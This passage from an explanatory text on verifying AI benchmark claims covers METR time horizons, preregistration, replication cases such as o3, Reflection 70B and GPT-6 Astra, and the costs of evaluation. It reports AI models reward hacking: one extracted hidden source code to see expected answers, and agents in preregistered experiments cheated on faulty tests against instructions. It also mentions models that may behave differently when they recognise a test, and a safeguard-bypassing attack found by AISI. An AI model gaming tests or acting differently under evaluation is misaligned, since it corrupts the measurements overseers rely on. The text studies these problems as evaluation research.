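Choices about exclusion can matter even more than choices about versions. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The group mostly pays skilled people to do its tasks and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

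Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's horizon was roughly 13 hours with reward-hacked successes counted and about 6 hours without them. An evaluator who decides how to treat such runs after seeing both numbers is choosing the headline result, whatever the reasons.

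The choice made a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating in it than in any other public model tested in the same harness. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
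| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that determine the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The rule for scoring cheating also affects how fast AI seems to improve. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon roughly doubled if cheating counts as failure, but grew more than twentyfold if it counts as success. METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure, so that choice didn't depend on how GPT-5.6 Sol performed. This makes 11.3 hours, despite its wide interval, the fairest figure to compare with GPT-5.4's 6 hours.

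Applying a fixed rule still requires judgement. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and people have to decide which runs fit that description. A good plan therefore also specifies who decides and what they may know, because reviewers who don't know how a ruling would change the score can't be swayed by its effect.

### A model preregistration

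OpenAI's playbook lists what an evaluation report should disclose, including the claim, the system, the budget and the treatment of reward hacking. A preregistration covers much the same ground before the test. Here is one for an invented Model M:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model M solves at least 70% of software-repair tasks like those in the team's hidden pool, with one attempt each. |
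| System | The version that its maker's API lists as M-2026-11-15, at the highest reasoning setting. If the maker replaces it during the test, the team starts again and reports both results. |
| Tasks | 400 tasks, which a program draws at random from a pool of 1,000. The team publishes a hash of the task file today. |
| Earlier exposure | Nobody on the team has run Model M on any task in the pool. The team tuned its harness on 60 other tasks. |
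| Harness and prompt | Version 2.3 of the team's code, with the prompt attached. |
| Budget | 2 million tokens and six hours per task, without web access. |
| Runs | One per task. |
| Scoring | A task counts as solved if the fix passes every test. There is no partial credit. |
| Failed runs | If the team's server crashes, it repeats the run once. A second crash, a refusal or an exhausted budget counts as a failure. |
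| Cheating | A run counts as a failure if the model reads the tests or writes code that recognises them. Two reviewers who don't know the total score decide, and a third settles disagreements. The team also reports the score under the two other treatments. |
| Decision rule | 298 or more solved tasks support the claim, and 261 or fewer contradict it. Anything in between is inconclusive. |
| Publication | The team publishes the result by 31 January, whatever it is, with a dated list of departures from the plan. |

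The decision rule is based on the standard error. If the system solves 298 tasks, it scores 74.5%, and the 95% interval begins just above 70%. If it solves 261, the interval ends just below 70%. Without such a rule, a developer could call a score of 71% confirmation, and a critic could call it a failure. The hash lets the team keep the tasks private now and prove later that it used the ones it planned to use.

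The entry on earlier exposure matters most for a hidden set and is the easiest to lie about. Hofman and colleagues include a similar question in their template, which has two parts. Researchers fill in the first part, which covers the problem and the measure of success, before training a model. They fill in the second part after training but before testing, describing the finished model and noting anything they have changed since the first part.

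### Seventeen preregistered experiments

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to write code aimed at the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated.

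Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and a predicted range for each result. A result outside that range shows that the prediction was wrong, even if the effect is statistically significant. Simulations based on earlier experiments determined the number of agents, usually 84 per condition. Fixing this number in advance prevents an experimenter from adding agents until a difference appears.

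Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. A gap that large would show up under almost any choice of analysis. Preregistration matters more for smaller differences and for comparisons that found no difference, which researchers are tempted to leave out. Vaid reports, for example, that an endorsement from the cheating agent made no difference, since 53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 of 84 without it.

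The experiments also show how exploratory results can shape a fixed test plan. In Experiment 2, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 7% of agents working alone in Experiment 1. Experiment 3 then tested possible causes under a new plan and traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents without it.

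Vaid still made some choices after seeing results. In Experiment 1, only 78% of the submissions that the cheating detector flagged were real cheats, so Vaid revised the detector, and in the next six experiments the figure was above 99%. Separate language models, which weren't told the experimental condition, checked every flag, so false alarms didn't count as cheating. Vaid also discloses planning the pooled analysis after running the experiments, but before fitting the first pooled model. With the two pooling methods, the odds of cheating after seeing an accepted cheat were 119 and 63 times the odds without seeing one. Both estimates show a very large effect, but only a plan made in advance could have settled which one to report first.

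The protocols are in the project's own repository, and Vaid will release them with the published article. Until then, outsiders have to take the dates and contents on trust. A public registry would have provided an independent date from the start.

### Earlier trials in machine learning

Machine learning conferences have tried a stricter form of preregistration. *The pre-registration workshop*, by the organisers of a 2021 event at NeurIPS, describes the process. Researchers submit a paper with no results, and reviewers judge the argument and the planned experiment. The researchers run the experiment only after the paper has been accepted, so a negative result can't lead to rejection. A small trial in computer vision took place in 2019, and a pilot at NeurIPS followed in 2020. *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, the pilot's proceedings, contains 23 papers, mostly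 on methods for building and training models. The proceedings show that researchers can work this way, but not that their results were more reliable than usual.

Hofman and colleagues observed six PhD students using their two-part preregistration template. Each had 90 minutes to build a model that predicts depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to their choices before training the model. One planned to fill gaps in the data with the average answer, and kept to that plan even after deciding that the most common answer was better.

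The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan and not report scores from repeated use of the test data. The other three described changing the model and testing it on the same data again, although they had just filled in a form meant to prevent that. Six students are too few to show how common this is, but filling in the form clearly wasn't enough to teach all of them why the test set should be used only once.

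### Exploration before the test

The main objection to preregistration is that good elicitation can't follow a fixed plan. Evaluators often don't know which prompt or harness suits a new model until they have seen it fail. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled after OpenAI changed two settings. An evaluator who had preregistered the official harness and kept to it would have badly underestimated the model.

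Evaluators can preregister a test and still explore, as long as they explore on different tasks. The evaluator tries prompts and harnesses on a development set, freezes the best setup, registers it and runs it once on the hidden tasks. Choosing the setup this way doesn't inflate the final score, because luck on the development tasks doesn't carry over to the hidden ones. METR follows this order, choosing a harness and fixing spurious failures on a small development set before moving to a larger, separate test set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that evaluators should record every change they make while tuning, with the reason and the effect on results.

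This answers most of the objection, but it works only if the development tasks resemble the hidden ones. A harness that discards old notes may do well on one-hour practice tasks and fail on ten-hour hidden tasks. METR also says that it often has to restart tests because the software breaks or a task needs fixing. A plan can cover some of this in advance, for example by allowing repairs to faults that would affect any model. For problems the plan doesn't cover, the evaluator can publish the planned and revised results side by side so readers can see how much the change mattered.

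A developer who wants to show the best a system can do may reasonably keep exploring on the real tasks. The result can still prove that the system solved particular problems, but it will tend to overestimate the system's success rate on new ones.

### Trial runs that nobody reports

Preregistration can't stop someone from running the test first and registering the plan afterwards. A developer could try 20 setups in private, write a plan around the one that scored highest and run it again. If the setups were equally good and the second run used new tasks, its lead over the others would vanish. Much of the lead would remain if the second run used the same tasks, because a setup that happened to suit those tasks would suit them again. A developer could also register ten plans and publish only the study that worked, unless someone else keeps a public list of all ten.

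In studies that use language models to label data, a researcher can reword the prompt until the labels show the desired effect. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest a way to rule out such trial runs. Researchers register their plan for a model that doesn't exist yet, with rules for which new release qualifies.

Researchers tested 11 setups on 20 models, using data in which the effect was absent. One task was to say which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and the models should have chosen the second day about half the time. The researchers counted a setup as successfully manipulated if a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. In 32 of 44 successful manipulations (73%), the same setup failed to produce the false effect on the next model.

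That figure should be compared with the failure rate expected by chance. Across all the models, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) reached 53%, so about 76% of the manipulated setups would have failed if success on one model had no bearing on the next. The waiting rule therefore seems to have reduced a dishonest researcher's chance of a false result to roughly that of someone who picked a setup at random. Preregistration should achieve this, but a threshold that 24% of results reach by accident is too low. On the other task, spotting reviews written by AI, 74% of manipulated setups failed on the next model, compared with about 88% expected without any carry-over, so some of the manipulation survived.

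An outside evaluator could use the same rule for capability tests by registering the tasks, harness and scoring before a model's release. The wait would be short, since in the period Thomas and colleagues studied, a researcher would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next eligible model. The rule can't constrain the model's developer, who has access to the model long before anyone else.

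Whoever runs the test's server can check a developer's account of its trial runs, but when a developer runs a benchmark on its own machines, only the developer has a record of how many times it tried. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish the score of every version it tests, including private ones, and to limit each provider to about three at a time. That would let readers apply the best-of-*N* correction themselves.

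## Independent replication of a claimed result

Outsiders can't count a developer's private trial runs, but they can retest the system. Retesting also checks premise 4, that the tested system and settings are the ones named in the claim, because outsiders usually have to use the version customers get. How much a matching score confirms depends on what the two tests have in common.

### Re-analysis, reproduction and replication

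Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 80% of 500 software-repair tasks. An outsider who regrades the model's published answers is doing a re-analysis, which needs no access to the model. In a reproduction, she runs the same model on the same tasks with the same settings to see whether it solves 80% again. In a replication, she tests the claim with new tasks, a new harness or a new team.

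| Kind of repeat | What stays the same | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis | The model's answers | Marking bugs, wrong answer keys, successes that came from cheating | A lucky run, or a model other than the one named |
| Reproduction | The model, tasks and settings | A lucky or selected run, undisclosed settings, a different model from the one on sale | Contamination, wrong answer keys, tasks that don't match the claim |
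| Replication | The claim | Contamination and overfitting (with new tasks), dependence on one harness (with a new harness) | Any flaw that the new test shares with the old one |

METR's review of GPT-5.4's cheating was a re-analysis, while Scale AI's rebuilt arithmetic test was a replication with new tasks. The more a replication differs from the original, the more kinds of error it can expose, but the harder a lower score is to interpret. When models did worse on the rebuilt ImageNet test, researchers had to compare many models before they could attribute the drop to slightly harder photographs.

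A claim can also fail even when every number in it is right. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of problems on which it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens fell from 93% to 33.1%.

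Someone else then ran the unedited model with its long "thinking" mode off, its default setting, and it scored between 44% and 52% with the same token budget. A strict reproduction would have kept the thinking mode on and probably found the sixfold gain again. Changing that one setting showed that the edit had mostly stopped the model from looping and had taught it little mathematics. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

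### What makes a repeat independent

People call a test independent when someone other than the developer runs it. That person may still depend on the developer for money, for the tasks, for the harness, for access to the model or for permission to publish. Two of the best-known outside tests had different mixtures of these ties:

| | Epoch AI's test of o3 (April 2025) | ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
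|---|---|---|
| Funding | OpenAI had paid for the benchmark | Donors, including AI companies, on a public list |
| Tasks | Mathematicians wrote them for Epoch, and OpenAI owned them | ARC Prize's own |
| Harness | Epoch's | ARC Prize's standard one, and one that uses OpenAI's features |
| Access | The released model | The model before its release |
| Right to publish | Any result, but at first not OpenAI's role | Any result, within 30 days of the model's release |

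An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its funding. If it needs the developer's consent to publish, the developer may block bad results while allowing good ones, which makes premise 5 false even when every test is run honestly. ARC Prize promises not to withhold, edit or delay a result at a sponsor's request. It also accepts free API credits from the companies it tests, on condition that they get no say in what it tests or when.

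A developer that controls who gets access to a model can influence a test without changing the tasks or the marking. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that enthusiasts got an early look at the model and sceptics didn't. If a developer picks early testers by their attitude, the first outside opinions come from a selected sample.

Safeguards can also change which model a tester measures. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got refusals when the model's filters flagged a question. Evaluators who used the API could count the task as a failure or let a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, recorded this fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index.

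If Fable 5 could have solved 80% of those tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 60%, the fallback would lower the total score by 1.6 points, and counting refusals as failures would lower it by 6.4. Either score may fairly describe what a customer gets, but neither measures Fable 5 alone. Anthropic didn't release the related Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so independent testers couldn't check its scores.

Outsiders depend least on the developer when they can run the whole system themselves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entries in that year's competition are open source and run offline. Anyone can therefore repeat their public results without the entrants' servers or consent.

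### How far a successful repeat should raise belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If a reader states her belief in a claim as odds, then a successful repeat changes it as follows:

odds after = odds before × Pr(success | claim true) / Pr(success | claim false).

Suppose a developer claims that Model M solves 80% of a certain kind of task, and a reader thinks the claim is as likely to be false as true. Another team tests the model with its own harness and new tasks. Assume for illustration that this replication would succeed 90% of the time if the claim is true, allowing for bad luck or a poor setup, and 10% of the time if it is false. A success is then 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as likely if the claim is true. If the replication succeeds, the reader's odds go from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, and their belief rises from 50% to 90%. A more sceptical reader who started at 20% would end at 69%.

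Now suppose the other team uses the same tasks. The claim might be false because of something in those tasks, such as leaked answers, and the repeat would then succeed as often as if the claim were true. Let *s* be the probability that a false claim is false for a reason that both tests share. Then

Pr(success | claim false) = 0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*).

| Probability *s* of a shared flaw, if the claim is false | Ratio | Belief after one success, starting from 50% |
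|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

More repeats on the same tasks don't solve the problem. After *n* successes the ratio is

0.9^*n* / (*s* × 0.9^*n* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1^*n*),

which never exceeds 1/*s*. With *s* = 0.8 the limit is 1.25, so belief can't rise above 56% even if a hundred teams get the same score. Two successes on separate sets of new tasks, with no shared flaw, would raise it to 99%.

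Several companies' models had memorised fixes from SWE-bench Verified, which could inflate the scores that every team measured. Agreement among teams that ran the same 500 tasks could show that they had run the test correctly, but it was weak evidence of how well the models would repair unfamiliar software. A private test reduces the risk of leaked answers, but a wrong answer key would still affect the results of every team that used it.

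When a repeat uses the same tasks as the original run, a failure is more informative than a success. With *s* = 0.8, a failed repeat lowers belief in the claim from 50% to 28%, while a successful one raises it only to 55%. A flaw shared by both runs would have helped the repeat succeed, so a failure suggests that something was wrong with the original run.

### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI demonstrated its model o3 in December 2024. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said on a livestream that every other model on offer scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 scored above 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (quoted in BusinessGhana). This means OpenAI let the model use an unusually large amount of computing per problem.

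OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch found that the released model solved about 10% of the problems. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch's own results to 18 April.

Chance can't explain the difference. Even if each score came from only 150 problems, a gap of 15 points would be about 3.5 standard errors. Nor can the wrong answer keys that Epoch corrected in 2026 account for much of it, because they lowered both figures. Three other explanations are on record:

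1. The December run used more computing. BusinessGhana calls the 25% a likely upper bound and notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's.
2. The released o3 was a different model. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, who said the company had optimised the production version to be cheaper and more useful in general. ARC Prize also found that the released o3 did significantly worse on its reasoning tests than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.
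3. The problems had changed, because Epoch used an updated version of FrontierMath.

Outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed. To find out, someone would have to run the December version on the April problems, or the April version with December's computing budget, and only OpenAI had the December version. Epoch therefore didn't reproduce OpenAI's test, and nobody outside the company confirmed or refuted the 25% result.

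Some readers suspected that OpenAI had trained on the problems. The April result is mild evidence against this, because training on them would probably have helped the released model too, unless OpenAI had trained that version separately.

Epoch's test did refute what many people had taken from the livestream, that the o3 they would be able to buy could solve a quarter of such problems. Chen had stated the condition about computing, so his sentence was accurate as far as anyone knows. But he exaggerated o3's lead by comparing its score with scores below 2% from models that, as far as the livestream showed, hadn't had the same computing budget. A customer who chose o3 for its mathematics would have done better with one of OpenAI's smaller models, since o4-mini and o3-mini at its high setting both beat it in Epoch's tests.

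### Reflection 70B

The case of o3 turned on which version people had tested. With Reflection 70B, outsiders couldn't even be sure whose model they were using.

In early September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the New York startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". He said his company had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to check its own answers for mistakes, and he put the weights online. On 7 September, according to VentureBeat (2024), Artificial Analysis reported that in its own testing Reflection scored the same on MMLU as the older Llama 3 70B and significantly worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposed to improve on.

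Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when his team uploaded the weights, and he gave Artificial Analysis access to a private API. The model it served performed impressively, though not as well as he had announced. The testers stressed that they couldn't verify what they were testing, and asked why Shumer had published a different version instead of the better one. He then uploaded new weights, but those did significantly worse than the private API, according to a statement by Artificial Analysis that Enigrand copied to the Hugging Face discussion page *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*.

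Users meanwhile found signs that the API was sometimes passing questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (The Decoder, *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance*, 2024). Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and ran the API, denied this but admitted that he hadn't been able to reproduce the scores he had given Shumer.

About a month after the announcement, Chaudhary published weights, training data and evaluation code, with a new set of scores. A further article by VentureBeat (2024) lists them beside the original ones:

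| Test | Announced | Chaudhary's re-run | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic questions) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |

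The change on HumanEval amounts to three of its 164 problems and could easily be chance. The drop on MATH is too large to be chance, since it would exceed three standard errors even on a sample of 500 problems. Chaudhary blamed a bug in his evaluation code that mishandled responses from an external API and inflated the MATH and GSM8K scores.

Some users had already doubted the GSM8K score without running anything. DailyAI's *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source LLM or a scam?* explains that some of the test's official answers are wrong, so a model could score over 99% only by giving the same wrong answers. This argument works only if more than about 1% of the official answers are wrong. It led people to suspect that the model had memorised the test, but Chaudhary's bug would explain the score without memorisation. Re-analysis was enough to justify doubting the score, but not to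 find the cause.

Chaudhary's re-run is weak evidence because nobody independent was involved. He had produced the original scores, and Shumer had invested in his company. One critic pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that matched the claims. Another critic, Yuchen Jin, whose company had hosted Reflection, noted that at least four of the original scores had changed, although Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two. The new MMLU score of 90.94% is also hard to reconcile with the one Artificial Analysis got from the September weights, unless the weights or prompts were different. Shumer conceded in October that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

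Open weights made the failure visible within days. If Shumer had offered the model only through an API, the first outside test would have been the one with impressive results, and people might have taken it as partial confirmation. Users also compared the published weights with Meta's and concluded that the model came from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, which no API test could have shown so directly. The outside testers used public benchmarks, where a success would have added little support for the claim, but their failure to get the announced scores counted heavily against it, for the reason given in the Bayesian example.

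### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

One outside organisation, ARC Prize, produced both of the conflicting numbers for GPT-6 Astra. It ran the model on its semi-private games before the launch in September 2026 and published the results on launch day. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations, as OpenAI had done in its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

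| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapted harness was also cheaper at the best settings. Its 99.9% result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other harness's 62.7%. Across the games and settings that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapted one. ARC Prize runs each test once, so oddities such as the dip at low effort may be chance, but the gap between the harnesses is too consistent across six settings to be chance.

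The gap remained with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In November, it scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's results, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anyone who reads the 99.9% as a claim about the model alone can reasonably call the 62.7% a failed replication. OpenAI's launch page said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the harness in that sentence. A score claimed without conditions should hold on the benchmark's standard harness, and this one didn't. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning in the adapted harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI (an AI that can learn any skill a human can, as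 efficiently) should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness for agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness and 30.16% with the standard one. Strands Agents ran the test itself, the result advertises its product, and its harness may help a model more than OpenAI's features do. If the result holds up, though, a near-perfect score in a tailored harness doesn't show that a model is better than Opus 5. Astra's score of 62.7% in the standard harness, compared with 30.16% for Opus 5, is some evidence that Astra is better.

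ARC Prize measured the 99.9% itself, on games that OpenAI's researchers hadn't seen, so this was not a failed attempt to replicate that score. In its view, the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with the memory features that its developer built for it.

OpenAI can also argue that the adapted harness is more realistic. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex use the same two features. The features let Astra remember its earlier reasoning, as the people who set ARC Prize's human baseline could, without giving it any information about the games.

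ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In a maze game, the model built its own navigation program. ARC Prize describes these results differently, as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools.

The two results are better read as support for two different claims than as a failed replication. As far as one run of each can show, Astra scores 99.9% with preserved reasoning and summaries, and 62.7% with only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's sentence is incomplete because it doesn't name the harness. If another team ran Astra with the adapted harness on new games of the same kind and got 70%, that would be a failure to replicate, and the 99.9% would no longer be credible.

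The two claims also support different comparisons. News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapted harness to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard one, which implied a lead of 92 points. When both use the standard harness, the lead is 55 points. That is still very large, so the progress was real but the coverage exaggerated it. No fair comparison is available for the adapted harness on the semi-private games, although OpenAI's own test on the public games suggests that Sol would also have done much better with it.

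### Taking measurement out of developers' hands

Developers currently run most of the tests in their launch announcements, and often test their competitors' models too. Fortune (2026) compared successive versions of OpenAI's launch page for Astra. One score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was 87.8% shortly after publication, 78% within three hours and 83% the next day. Those figures would fit 36, 32 and 34 right answers out of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. Re-marking or re-running a few problems could therefore explain the changes, but readers still saw three different scores for the model from one of Anthropic's competitors.

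Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists and 99.99% on the live page. A spokesperson said adjustments between a draft and the final version were normal. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and the final figure is close to ARC Prize's result at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher-scoring setting.

Testing methods also differ between companies and from one release to the next. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic usually ran all 500 and averaged over 25 runs for one model and 5 for others. The scores aren't directly comparable, though each choice may be reasonable.

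Critics of this practice propose that outside organisations run every benchmark that appears in a launch announcement:

1. At least a week before release, the developer gives the outside organisation access to a version of the model very close to the final one, and names the tests it wants.
2. The organisation runs them by a standard method. If the developer asks, it also runs them with the developer's harness and reports both scores.
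3. It publishes all the results on launch day.
4. Several funders share the cost, so that no single one can end the work by withdrawing, and developers have no seats on the board.

Developers could also hand over their internal tests, which would stay private but be used to score competitors' models. The scheme is modelled on Euro NCAP, which has given new cars independent crash-test ratings since 1997. Carmakers don't have to take part, but many do because good ratings help sell cars. The comparison is imperfect because a crash-test laboratory has the actual car, while an AI evaluator usually reaches the model only through the developer's servers.

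The main objection to independent replication is that outsiders are worse at drawing out what a system can do. Developers know which settings a model was trained with, and they have the most time to experiment. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 wasn't the first surprise of this kind, and that it had earlier traced poor results on another public benchmark to a harness that dropped the model's reasoning. It also says GPT-5.5 does better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness summarises old material. In its guide for outside evaluators, OpenAI treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure.

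In the Bayesian example, weak elicitation makes failures less informative. Suppose outsiders fail to draw out a real ability 40% of the time instead of 10%, and everything else stays the same. A failed repeat on new tasks then lowers belief from 50% to 31%, rather than to 10%. A success is still strong evidence and raises belief to 86%.

But outsiders aren't always weaker. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build their own harness and found a single attack that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. This shows that skilled outsiders with enough time can find behaviour that the developer's protections were meant to prevent. It doesn't prove that they would match a developer at getting the best mathematics out of a model, because their expertise was in attacking safeguards.

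The outsider can answer most of the objection by also running the developer's preferred setup. ARC Prize already uses this arrangement, in which the developer supplies its knowledge of the model and the outsider controls the hidden tasks, the marking, the number of runs and the publication. A harness tuned to the public tasks would raise scores on the hidden ones only slightly, unless it suited that whole type of task.

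A regulator who wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network should look at the higher of the two scores, since an attacker can also build a good harness. A company choosing between two models for the same software should look first at their scores in the shared harness, then try both models in its own.

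## Practical limits on verifying a claim

Running a model in two harnesses costs about twice as much as running it in one, and outsiders can't do either unless the developer provides the model. Developers can test any version of a model as often as they can afford, but they can't be sure that it behaves normally when it recognises a test, and some of their findings are too dangerous to publish.

| Limit | Effect on the developer | Effect on an outside evaluator |
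|---|---|---|
| Cost | Pays what the computing costs it | Pays retail prices or relies on donated credits |
| Access | Has every version of its own models, but not of its competitors' | Has the versions that developers provide |
| Behaviour under test | Can't rule out that the model recognises the test | Has the same problem, often without records of the model's reasoning |
| Secrecy for safety | Has the evidence but can't publish it | Has to trust people who have seen the evidence |

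### What a test costs

ARC Prize caps its evaluations at $10,000 per run and publishes the score of a single run. But its runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000 and $26,000. The foundation may have made an exception, or it may not count donated computing towards the cap, since it reports costs at retail prices and accepts free credits from AI companies.

A single run leaves some chance in the score even if the tasks never change. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a model always solves 40 of them, never solves 20, and solves each of the remaining 40 half the time. Its average score is 60%, but a single run has a standard error of

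√(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.032,

or about 3 points. Four runs would halve the error and, at $10,000 each, cost $40,000. Large developers can afford such repeats more easily. Anthropic averaged one model's SWE-bench Verified score over 25 runs.

Technical failures can also limit which results outsiders can publish. ARC Prize leaves out a reasoning setting if the developer's API fails too often for the test to finish, and explains the omission. These failures are more common at higher settings, where a model usually does best, so the missing result may be the model's best.

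Small teams have even less money. ARC Prize lets them spend up to $10,000 running a submission but reimburses at most $2,500, and only for a new high score that it has verified.

### Why a limited budget gives a lower bound

The UK's AI Security Institute found that giving models ten times as many tokens in its simulated cyberattacks improved their performance by up to 59%. A 59% gain would take a model from 10 steps of a 32-step attack to about 16. Performance was still rising at the larger budget, so nobody knows how much more it would improve with additional tokens.

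Let *s*(*h*, *b*) be a model's true success rate in harness *h* with budget *b*. The best that the model can do is

*C* = max *s*(*h*, *b*),

where the maximum covers every harness and budget that a capable user might choose. An evaluator measures *s* for only one or a few combinations, and none of those can exceed *C*. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on the model's best performance. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, *C* must be higher.

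This holds for the true success rate, but an observed score can exceed *C* because of luck, contamination or reward hacking. Reward hacking accounted for more than half of METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4. An evaluator has to deal with these problems before calling a score a lower bound.

A lower bound can support the claim that a model solves at least 60% of some kind of task, but not the claim that it is unable to do the rest. A developer therefore has to spend much more on testing to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous than to show that it is strong.

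*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in AISI's hardest simulation so far, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The model succeeded every time. If AISI had stopped each run at 10 million tokens, at least half would have ended long before succeeding, and the model might have looked harmless.

That price is about $2.30 per million tokens. At the same rate, a 100-task test using up to 100 million tokens per task could cost $23,000, more than twice ARC Prize's cap, and four runs could cost $92,000.

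Evaluators with a fixed budget have to choose between longer runs and more runs. In an earlier simulation, AISI gave three older models an average of 15 runs each of up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 of up to 100 million. The longer runs come closer to a model's best performance, but with a third as many of them, the standard error is about 1.7 times as large.

OpenAI recommends that evaluators also consider the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. At $20 per attempt and a 5% success rate, a success costs $400 on average, which is worth paying for a criminal who expects to steal more than that. The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. Repeated attempts don't help with a task that the model fails every time.

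### The version an outsider gets

Outsiders often get a new model only shortly before its release, and long tasks use up much of that time. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours in the same AISI simulation. An evaluator who uses each run to improve the harness before the next could complete three such runs in a week. Renting more machines would let her do more runs at once but wouldn't give her more rounds of improvement, so a short window limits elicitation more than the number of runs.

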